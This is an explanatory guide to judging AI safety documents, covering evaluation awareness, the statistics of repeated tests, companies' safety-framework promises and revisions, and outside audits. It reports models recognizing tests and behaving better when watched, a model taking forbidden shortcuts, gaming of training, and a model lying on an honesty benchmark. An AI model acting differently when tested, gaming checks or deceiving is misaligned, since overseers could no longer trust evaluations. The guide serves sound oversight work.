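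A percentage reported without a count is a sign of too few trials. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers who complained that OpenAI did not give even the number of test items for one of Astra's accuracy tests. Rounded figures can hide the same problem, since "0%" may mean none of 50 or none of 50,000. If there were no failures, a reader who knows the count can divide three by it to get an upper bound on the failure rate, then judge whether that bound is low enough for the harm in question. One failure in a thousand may be tolerable when a chatbot gives a rude answer but not when an agent has access to a hospital's records.

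### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. If a model behaved well only when it noticed a test, it would pass and then misbehave in real use. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which meant dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

Researchers can measure a model's awareness of being tested by asking it whether a transcript comes from a test, as Li and colleagues did, or by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being in one. They can also look for signs of awareness inside the model, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo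 Research, a laboratory in Singapore, also found awareness in several Chinese models.

| Model | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Remarks about being in a test, from early to late in training | 20% rising to 80% | Li and colleagues |
| Nine models (2025) | Telling tests from real use (AUROC) | Up to 0.83 overall, 0.95 on tasks with tools | Li and colleagues |
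| Twelve models (2026) | Telling tests from real use (AUROC) | 0.76 to 0.89 | Li and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.6 (2026) | Neo Research's awareness score | 60% | Constantin |
| GPT-5.5 | Remarks about being in a test, in Apollo's scenarios | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | The same, at equal reasoning effort | 41.1% (50.6% at maximum effort) | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) | Internal signs of awareness linked to a choice the model made | 43%, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 | cheema |

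AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The measures in the table differ too much to compare across rows, but newer models generally score higher than older ones on the same measure. In Li and colleagues' study, the newest model scored highest within each of the three proprietary families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). Counts of written remarks about being tested give only a minimum for how often models recognize tests, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

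Recognizing a test need not change what a model does. The evidence on this point is mixed:

- Anthropic suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with suspecting a fake scenario. As Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo explained in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.
- A blogger added one sentence to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, calls the findings very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work.
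- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the reverse of the usual worry. Six models behaved *less* safely in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its score substantially, upward if the description was right and downward if it was wrong.
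- Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that awareness was significantly higher than in earlier models but had so far had only modest effects on behavior.

These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the model and on whether it guesses what the testers want. A model may be careless if it thinks it is in a harmless puzzle, and behave better than usual if it suspects a test of honesty. A company therefore has to measure the effect for each model and test. cheema complains that Anthropic did not do this for Mythos 5.2, and that the card gives the 43% figure but hardly any estimate of whether, or how much, awareness made the model look safer.

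OpenAI partly checked whether Astra behaved better than Sol because it suspected a test. When OpenAI replayed its own coding tasks with Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI then excluded every task in which either Astra or Sol had voiced suspicion. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so voiced awareness does not seem to explain its better record, though unvoiced awareness might.

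Companies sometimes admit that a test no longer works. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which withheld full results from scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame a person for financial crimes. The model had recognized all three scenarios, and Anthropic wrote that "we do not trust it to be representative" of the test. In the Astra card, Apollo similarly said that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given how often it recognized the tests and how little time Apollo had. Such a statement should lower readers' confidence in the result but raise their confidence in whoever wrote it. If a document reports excellent conduct but never mentions whether the model recognized the tests, readers cannot tell whether that conduct would continue in real use.

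Companies can make tests more realistic when a model may be recognizing them as tests. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Apollo could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. Anthropic replied that this did not undermine its assessment that the model was safe, but called it an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios had to become more realistic.

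### Why more tests may add very little

Long documents usually report many tests, and many passes look like strong evidence. They are strong evidence if the tests have different weaknesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. A single pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75. If three tests are independent, so that passing one does not make an unsafe model any likelier to pass the next, the ratios multiply:

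> 4.75 × 4.75 × 4.75 ≈ 107

A reader who began at 50% should now be about 99% confident that the model is safe.

Now suppose half of unsafe models recognize all three tests and pass them, while the other half still pass each test 20% of the time.

> P(three passes | safe) = 0.95³ ≈ 0.857
>
> P(three passes | unsafe) = (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.2³) = 0.504
>
> likelihood ratio = 0.857 ÷ 0.504 ≈ 1.7

The same three passes should now leave the reader only 63% confident that the model is safe. More tests of the same kind can't fix this, because at least half of unsafe models will always pass. The probability that an unsafe model passes every test is therefore never below 0.5, and the probability that a safe model does is never above 1. Dividing the second by the first gives a ratio of at most 2.

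| Tests passed | Ratio if the tests are independent | Ratio if half of unsafe models recognize them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 107 | 1.7 |
| 10 | About 5.8 million | 1.2 |

In the last column, ten passes are weaker evidence of safety than three. Safe models occasionally fail, but models that recognize the tests never do, so a long perfect record makes it slightly more likely that the model recognizes the tests.

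The shared flaw can weaken the evidence even if it is rare. If only one in ten unsafe models recognized the tests, three passes would have a ratio of 8, and more passes could never raise it above 10. The same arithmetic applies to flaws other than evaluation awareness, such as when every test uses the same weak prompts or one automated grader misses the same kind of misbehavior each time.

A document's length is a poor guide to the strength of its evidence. Thirty pages of passes from similar simulated scenarios may provide scarcely more evidence than the first three. A reader learns more by asking whether the tests could all have missed the same problem. For example, replayed real conversations have their own faults, but a model is less likely to recognize them as tests than it is to recognize invented scenarios, so they can add evidence that another invented scenario would not.

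### What a bad result adds

An imperfect test can still reveal danger, and companies have acted on such results. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to make biological weapons. OpenAI says it turned failures it observed in long-running models into tests, and that improving on those tests led to safer behavior in real use. Williams and colleagues found that their replay method would have exposed, before release, how GPT-5.1 gamed its training, though it later misjudged how common the same behavior would be in GPT-5.4.

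Failures are often more informative than passes because most of the flaws described above help unsafe models pass, and few make safe models fail. With the invented numbers, a safe model fails a test 5% of the time. An unsafe one fails 80% of the time, or 40% if half of unsafe models recognize the test.

| Result of one test | Ratio without the flaw | Ratio with the flaw | Confidence in safety with the flaw, starting from 50% |
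|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 4.75 | 1.6 | 61% |
| Fail | 1/16 | 1/8 | 11% |

The flaw removes most of a pass's value as evidence, but a failure still lowers the odds of safety by a factor of eight. The difference is greater in tests of dangerous abilities, because one success proves that the model can do the task, while any number of unsuccessful attempts may only mean that nobody has found the right approach.

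Bad results can also mislead. The six models Hsu and Arnesen studied looked worse in tests than they were in use. AISI says its evidence about Astra would be notably weaker if the model attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were simulated, and it is running more experiments to check this. A failure is also weaker evidence of danger if safe models often fail the same test.

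A company that finds a fault will normally train the model to correct it. If the model then passes the same test, it may have become safer in general or may only have learned to handle that situation. OpenAI dealt with this in the Astra card by building some of its tests after training had finished. It also took half of its jailbreak test prompts from an attacking model whose output it had not used in training. If a company doesn't report precautions like these, a large improvement on a familiar test deserves much less weight.

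## Checking promises against releases and later versions

A test result describes a model at one moment, but a safety framework consists mostly of promises about when the company will test its models, what it will publish, and what would make it hold back a release. Outsiders can check many of these promises without access to the model. They need the version of the framework that applied on the release date, whatever the company published with the release, and the next version of the framework.

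### How to make the comparison

A spreadsheet with one row for each promise is enough.

1. Copy out every promise that names a trigger and an action, and ideally a date. A promise to publish a risk report every three to six months qualifies, but a promise to keep investigating a problem does not.
2. For each new model, note whether the trigger occurred, what the company did and where it says so.
3. Mark the promise as kept, broken, disputed or impossible to judge from outside.
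4. Compare each version of the framework with the next, including the footnotes, and note how soon before or after a release each change came.

Comparing versions matters because a company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy called for tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that one round of tests in 2024 finished three days late. The new version, published that October, extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. Someone who read only the new text would not have known that the company had missed a deadline.

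Anthropic admitted other lapses at the same time. It had replaced one set of tests without updating the policy and had left out some basic elicitation techniques. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned. It judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, which is easy to accept for the three-day delay but harder to verify for the weak elicitation. The admission counts in Anthropic's favor because outsiders could hardly have discovered most of these lapses.

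A company's own list of changes helps, but it can give a poor idea of which changes matter. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a full paragraph explaining a May 2025 revision to a single footnote, but only two sentences and a link for the complete rewrite of February 2026. Anthropic keeps old versions online and offers marked-up comparisons for several of them, but not for the rewrite, so readers have to compare it with the previous version themselves.

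### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the first comprehensive check of AI companies' promises. It scores all 16 signatories, most of which signed in 2023, on eight commitments ranging from testing models for dangerous abilities to labeling AI-generated content. Many were vague, so the researchers used the commitments' own wording to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, companies had promised to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run it. The researchers split this promise into three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

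A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Scores for protecting model weights averaged only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

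Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports, so a company that did something but never described it in public scored 0. The 54% is therefore not the share of promises that companies kept. Only one of the eight commitments, public reporting, was a promise to publish, so a missing document is a breach of that commitment alone. A company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its weights, and some signatories mostly don't develop models, so the 17% is weak evidence of poor security. Apple also had much less time than the others, since it signed only in July 2024.

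A high score is also limited evidence, because a company may have promised only what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making commitments, companies publish a report on what they did about each one. That would help readers see whether the promises had changed anything.

The commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Companies also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where that would increase risk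 or reveal sensitive business information.

Anyone can compare the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with the frameworks that companies have published. Sixteen companies signed the commitments at Seoul, and four joined later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline for publishing a framework, METR counted twelve, so by that count eight signatories had none. Only eight of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting development, although the signatories had promised to halt both development and deployment if necessary.

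### Releases in dispute

A company that has published a framework and says it complied is harder to judge. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents several such cases from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. The group campaigns for stricter rules, so its findings are best treated as leads to check against the companies' own words.

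Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said that the March release was experimental and that the card would come when the model was generally available. Critics, including a group of British lawmakers, objected that the public was already using it. People who used the model in those weeks did so without Google's test results, though the delay doesn't show that Google skipped the tests.

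**Google's Deep Think.** On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said it had done additional evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

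The inference is plausible but not proved, since extra computing time can raise a model's score considerably. Google may also have kept its promise as written, because the quoted rule requires evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them. But its two replies are hard to reconcile, because the additional evaluations were necessary only if the old ones weren't enough, and in that case readers needed to see the new ones. Outsiders can't judge whether Google kept this promise.

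**OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.** This dispute is about the meaning of a clause in OpenAI's framework. For a model with High capability in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards that include protections against the model itself, in case it deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on February 5, 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time and wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out the protections against misalignment, and said this also broke California's Senate Bill 53, which makes a developer's own framework binding.

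OpenAI denied both charges. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these protections only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said its tests and its experts' judgment indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

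The evidence on the model's autonomy is mixed. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, outside security testers report that the model completed none of their long attack scenarios and failed to keep its reasoning coherent from one stage to the next, which supports OpenAI. But in the system card, OpenAI credits the model with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons".

OpenAI also applied two standards of proof in the same release. It treated the model's cyber abilities as High because it could not rule out that they were, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent even though it says it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on substitute tests. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, its own reading of the clause would have required the protections.

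The timing also weakens OpenAI's explanation. The company predicted in its November 2025 card for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that its models would cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". It therefore had more than two months to clarify the clause. A clarification then would have been more credible, because no release yet depended on it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards.

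**xAI's limit on dishonesty.** In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models say things they don't believe when they have a reason to. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. She replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

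This is the strongest of the four accusations, because 71.9% is clearly above the 50% limit and the only defense is an exception for coding models. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%, just inside the limit. But a model that lies in nearly half of such tests is not reassuring, and a company that tests several versions of a model can pick one that falls just below a cut-off. Still, xAI's numerical limit made its conduct easier to check than Google's or OpenAI's, so a ranking that counted only proven breaches would put xAI at a disadvantage for writing the clearest rule.

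In all four disputes, the company said its promise did not cover the product. Google called one model experimental and another an existing model, OpenAI said its model lacked autonomy, and xAI said its model was for coding. Readers should therefore look closely at the words that define a promise's scope, such as "release", "new model" and "deployment". A customer or official can also ask in advance whether a promise will cover the next product, so that the company has to answer before it knows which answer will suit it.

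### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

A company can also change the promise openly. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which meant pausing if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

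| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Delays only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Help with known chemical and biological weapons | A package of safeguards called ASL-3 | At least the same safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | A commitment for more capable future models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
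| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, which also cover some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out two situations in which the company would delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead, and it would wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. In the second, all its serious competitors can already make such an argument, and it would wait until its own precautions were as good as theirs. Neither commitment would apply if Anthropic were level with a careless competitor. Yet Anthropic justifies changing its policy by citing this situation, which it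 considers likely enough to prepare for.

The old promise was always conditional. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in earlier versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The default has now changed from strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if others did less to weaker ones that it may strengthen if others do more. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

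Readers of Anthropic's announcement (2026) could easily have missed how much had changed. The company explained at length why it was separating its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, but it never used the word "pause".

### Arguments about the rewrite

Anthropic mainly argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if one careful company stops, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic adds that some of the strongest protections are beyond any single company. It cites a study by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and would probably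 require government help.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a different reason. He says the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced a ruinous pause. He says he felt this pressure but doesn't believe it led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. His account matters to readers of system cards because he is an insider describing pressure on the judgments those cards rely on.

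Suppose he is right, and consider some invented numbers. A company correctly reports 95% of harmless models as below a threshold. It also wrongly reports 20% of dangerous models as below the threshold when little depends on the verdict, but pressure raises that error rate to 50% when an unfavorable verdict would force a pause.

> likelihood ratio of a "below threshold" verdict, low pressure = 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75
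>
> likelihood ratio of the same verdict, high pressure = 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9

A reader who was initially 50% confident that the model is harmless should become 83% confident in the first case but only 66% confident in the second, so the stricter promise has made the company's verdicts less informative.

The strict promise could still keep more dangerous models off the market. If the company always keeps it, the only dangerous models it releases without adequate safeguards are the 50% it misjudged. Under the flexible policy it misjudges 20% and recognizes the other 80%, but it may release some share *r* of those anyway:

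> dangerous models released, strict promise = 0.50
>
> dangerous models released, flexible policy = 0.20 + (0.80 × r)

With these figures, the flexible policy is safer only if *r* is below 37.5%. If the company went ahead with half of the models it knew to be dangerous, it would release 60% of all dangerous models. Karnofsky's argument therefore also depends on what a company does after it honestly judges a model to be dangerous. Anthropic has left that largely to its own judgment, with some new checks. If it decides to go ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks, it must say so in its risk report. If that comparison plays a major role, its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

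The comparison also assumes that the company would have kept the strict promise. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely. They describe three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, leave it in writing and use the escape clause later, or drop it and explain why. They were mostly critical at first but came to prefer dropping it and explaining why. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

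Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that admitting the change early was better than silently breaking the promise later, but objects that people had relied on the promise. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a critic that the conditions under which the company committed to pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic benefited from the stronger impression because it made people more willing to support the company or work there.

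Both sides can be right, as Habryka himself says. The old promise may have been unworkable, and dropping it may have been sensible, but the promise gave outsiders little assurance about the situation they cared about most. A promise that the company can revise is a guide to its behavior only until the company would rather revise it than comply. Readers had some warning, because the policy always allowed for changes and contained the escape clause, but many of them evidently took the word "commitment" to mean more.

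### Later revisions and other companies

By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the new policy four more times.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April 2) | Defines the threshold for automated AI research as a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Mostly clarification, though it rules out the reading that would probably be easier to meet |
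| 3.2 (April 29) | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 (May 26) | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Depends on how one reads the two definitions |
| 3.4 (July 8) | Leaves the research threshold uncrossed if AI speeds up research but overall progress does not accelerate; requires Anthropic to share complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, not with all who have regular clearance; requires it to disclose every redaction | Looser on the first two, stricter on the third |

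The threshold for automated research deserves the most attention, because Anthropic changed it twice in just over three months and other promises depend on it. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", which can trigger an outside review of the risk report and the commitments to delay. A narrower definition can therefore postpone both. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI and has found this hard to define. The difficulty is believable, but it means outsiders cannot predict when the promises will take effect.

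Other companies have made similar changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that in July 2026 outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, so this conclusion, too, is worth checking against the texts.

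OpenAI's April 2025 framework said that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and then announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta was more categorical in the 2025 text that METR quotes, saying it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and it could not mitigate the risk. Anyone assessing Meta today can look for that sentence in the current framework and note what has replaced it.

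Conditions about competitors make each company's promise depend partly on the least careful developer, so a buyer who wants to know whether OpenAI will keep its safeguards also has to know what its rivals are doing.

### Promises kept at a cost

Companies have also kept inconvenient promises. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it took the precaution of applying the ASL-3 safeguards its policy called for. These included tighter security and filters that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters, and it has kept them under version 3.0 of the policy. Without the written rule, a team under pressure to launch could more easily have decided that an uncertain risk did not justify the work.

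Comparing versions shows that Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the same release. The standard had previously left only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state out of its scope, and it now left out all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a would-be weapons maker was more likely to get around the filters with a jailbreak than to steal the model, and that very few employees could steal it anyway. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard. In the spreadsheet, this promise belongs under "kept", with a note that Anthropic had just made it easier to keep.

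Anthropic has also said that it could adopt these safeguards at reasonable cost, but that it might not be able to do so for the stronger ones its old policy would later have required. Its record is therefore consistent, since it kept one promise at moderate cost and withdrew another before the cost became very high. The kept promise is good evidence that Anthropic will keep others of moderate cost, but weak evidence about costlier ones.

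A smaller promise required mainly staff time. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Anthropic. The company had concluded that the model was below the threshold at which its policy required such an analysis, but it published the report anyway because it found that conclusion increasingly hard to support with confidence.

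In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cybersecurity, Critical. The pressure that Karnofsky describes would push a company to avoid that rating, so the decision makes OpenAI's lower ratings for other models somewhat more credible.

However, the rating was a smaller sacrifice than it may appear, because it also signaled to customers and governments that OpenAI had an exceptionally powerful model, and it did not prevent the launch. The label also does not show that the required safeguards were in place or that they worked, which was the point in dispute with GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their promises in ways that still let them release their models, so neither case shows what they would do if keeping a promise meant giving up a major release.

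## Finding out who checked, what they saw and who paid them

Outsiders can compare a company's promise with its releases, but only someone with access to the company's records and models can see whether staff ran a test as described or why they judged a safeguard sufficient. In a third-party audit, an outside body with access to non-public information checks a company's claims. AI companies now often mention outside checks in their safety documents. How much such a check adds depends heavily on the arrangement between the company and the checker. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with polluting factories in India.

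### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure emissions on three visits and report to the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed recertification every two years and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

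Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and the experiment ran through 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

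- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, which they called back-checks.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect to be checked. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had reported readings in a narrow band just under the limit for 73% of the plants, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

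The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a favorable audit was worth. In the back-checks, 44.3% of readings were over the limit under the old system and 38.5% under the new one. Auditors' reports of compliance exceeded the true figure by 28.8 and 5.4 percentage points respectively. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, then:

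> P(reported compliant | over the limit), old system = 28.8 ÷ 44.3 ≈ 0.65
>
> P(reported compliant | over the limit), new system = 5.4 ÷ 38.5 ≈ 0.14
>
> likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.5 under the old system, and 1 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 7 under the new one

If someone thought a reading was 50% likely to be within the limit, a favorable audit should have raised their estimate to about 61% under the old system and about 88% under the new one. The auditors had the same qualifications and filled in the same forms under both systems.

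Plants also polluted less once they expected accurate reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

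The researchers made the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, though, which suggests that it had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. AI differs in at least one important way, because there is no agreed instrument for measuring how dangerous a model is, whereas an engineer can measure a chimney again the following week.

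### Questions to ask about an outside review

A reader who finds an outside reviewer's name in a safety document can ask about the arrangement:

1. Who chose the reviewer, and who paid?
2. What could the reviewer see?
3. How long did the work take, and did it finish before the release?
4. Could the reviewer publish without the company's permission?
5. Did anyone change the review, the document or the model after the reviewer reported?

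Payment can compromise even a large and respected auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was auditing some work it had helped design, and it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client.

An unpaid reviewer can also depend on the company. AI companies decide who gets access to unreleased models and internal documents, so a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Random assignment would weaken this incentive, as it did in Gujarat, but AI companies still choose their reviewers. Brundage and colleagues want payment to be independent of the findings and call for urgent research into ways to fund audits without relying on the audited company.

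Brundage and colleagues report that outside testers rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, with a fraction of the staff and computing power available to the company's own testers. Outside testers can still find a fault quickly, as SecureBio did within four days of receiving GPT-6.2 Astra, but finding nothing in four days would have been much weaker evidence.

### Two reviews by METR

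METR carried out two outside reviews in 2026 that show how much these arrangements vary. It examined Anthropic's reasoning in one and tested an OpenAI model in the other.

| | Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Review the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk by automating research | Measure how well the model completes long software tasks |
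| Access | Internal documents, the questions from a staff survey, written answers from Anthropic | The final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire |
| Timing | March 6 to April 27, after the model's release | Before release; published on June 26, the day OpenAI announced the model |
| Permission to publish | Anthropic could remove sensitive details or veto the whole review | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |

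Anthropic based its conclusion about risks from automated R&D mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most skeptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

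Five of the 16 participants at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed people to change their answers, but it had only summaries of the conversations. It also noted that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could push the results toward lower risk.

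METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the risk report. A reader told only that an outside reviewer had endorsed Anthropic's conclusion wouldn't know that the reviewer thought Anthropic hadn't adequately supported it.

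METR shared drafts with Anthropic and then wrote two versions of its review. The original covers the risk report as METR received it, and the updated version assumes that Anthropic will correct the survey result. METR treats the way Anthropic presented its evidence as a significant issue in the original, but has no complaint about it in the summary of the updated version. METR published both and recommends the original. It did much the same in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 before and after changes. Publishing both versions lets readers see what the company got wrong before the outside review.

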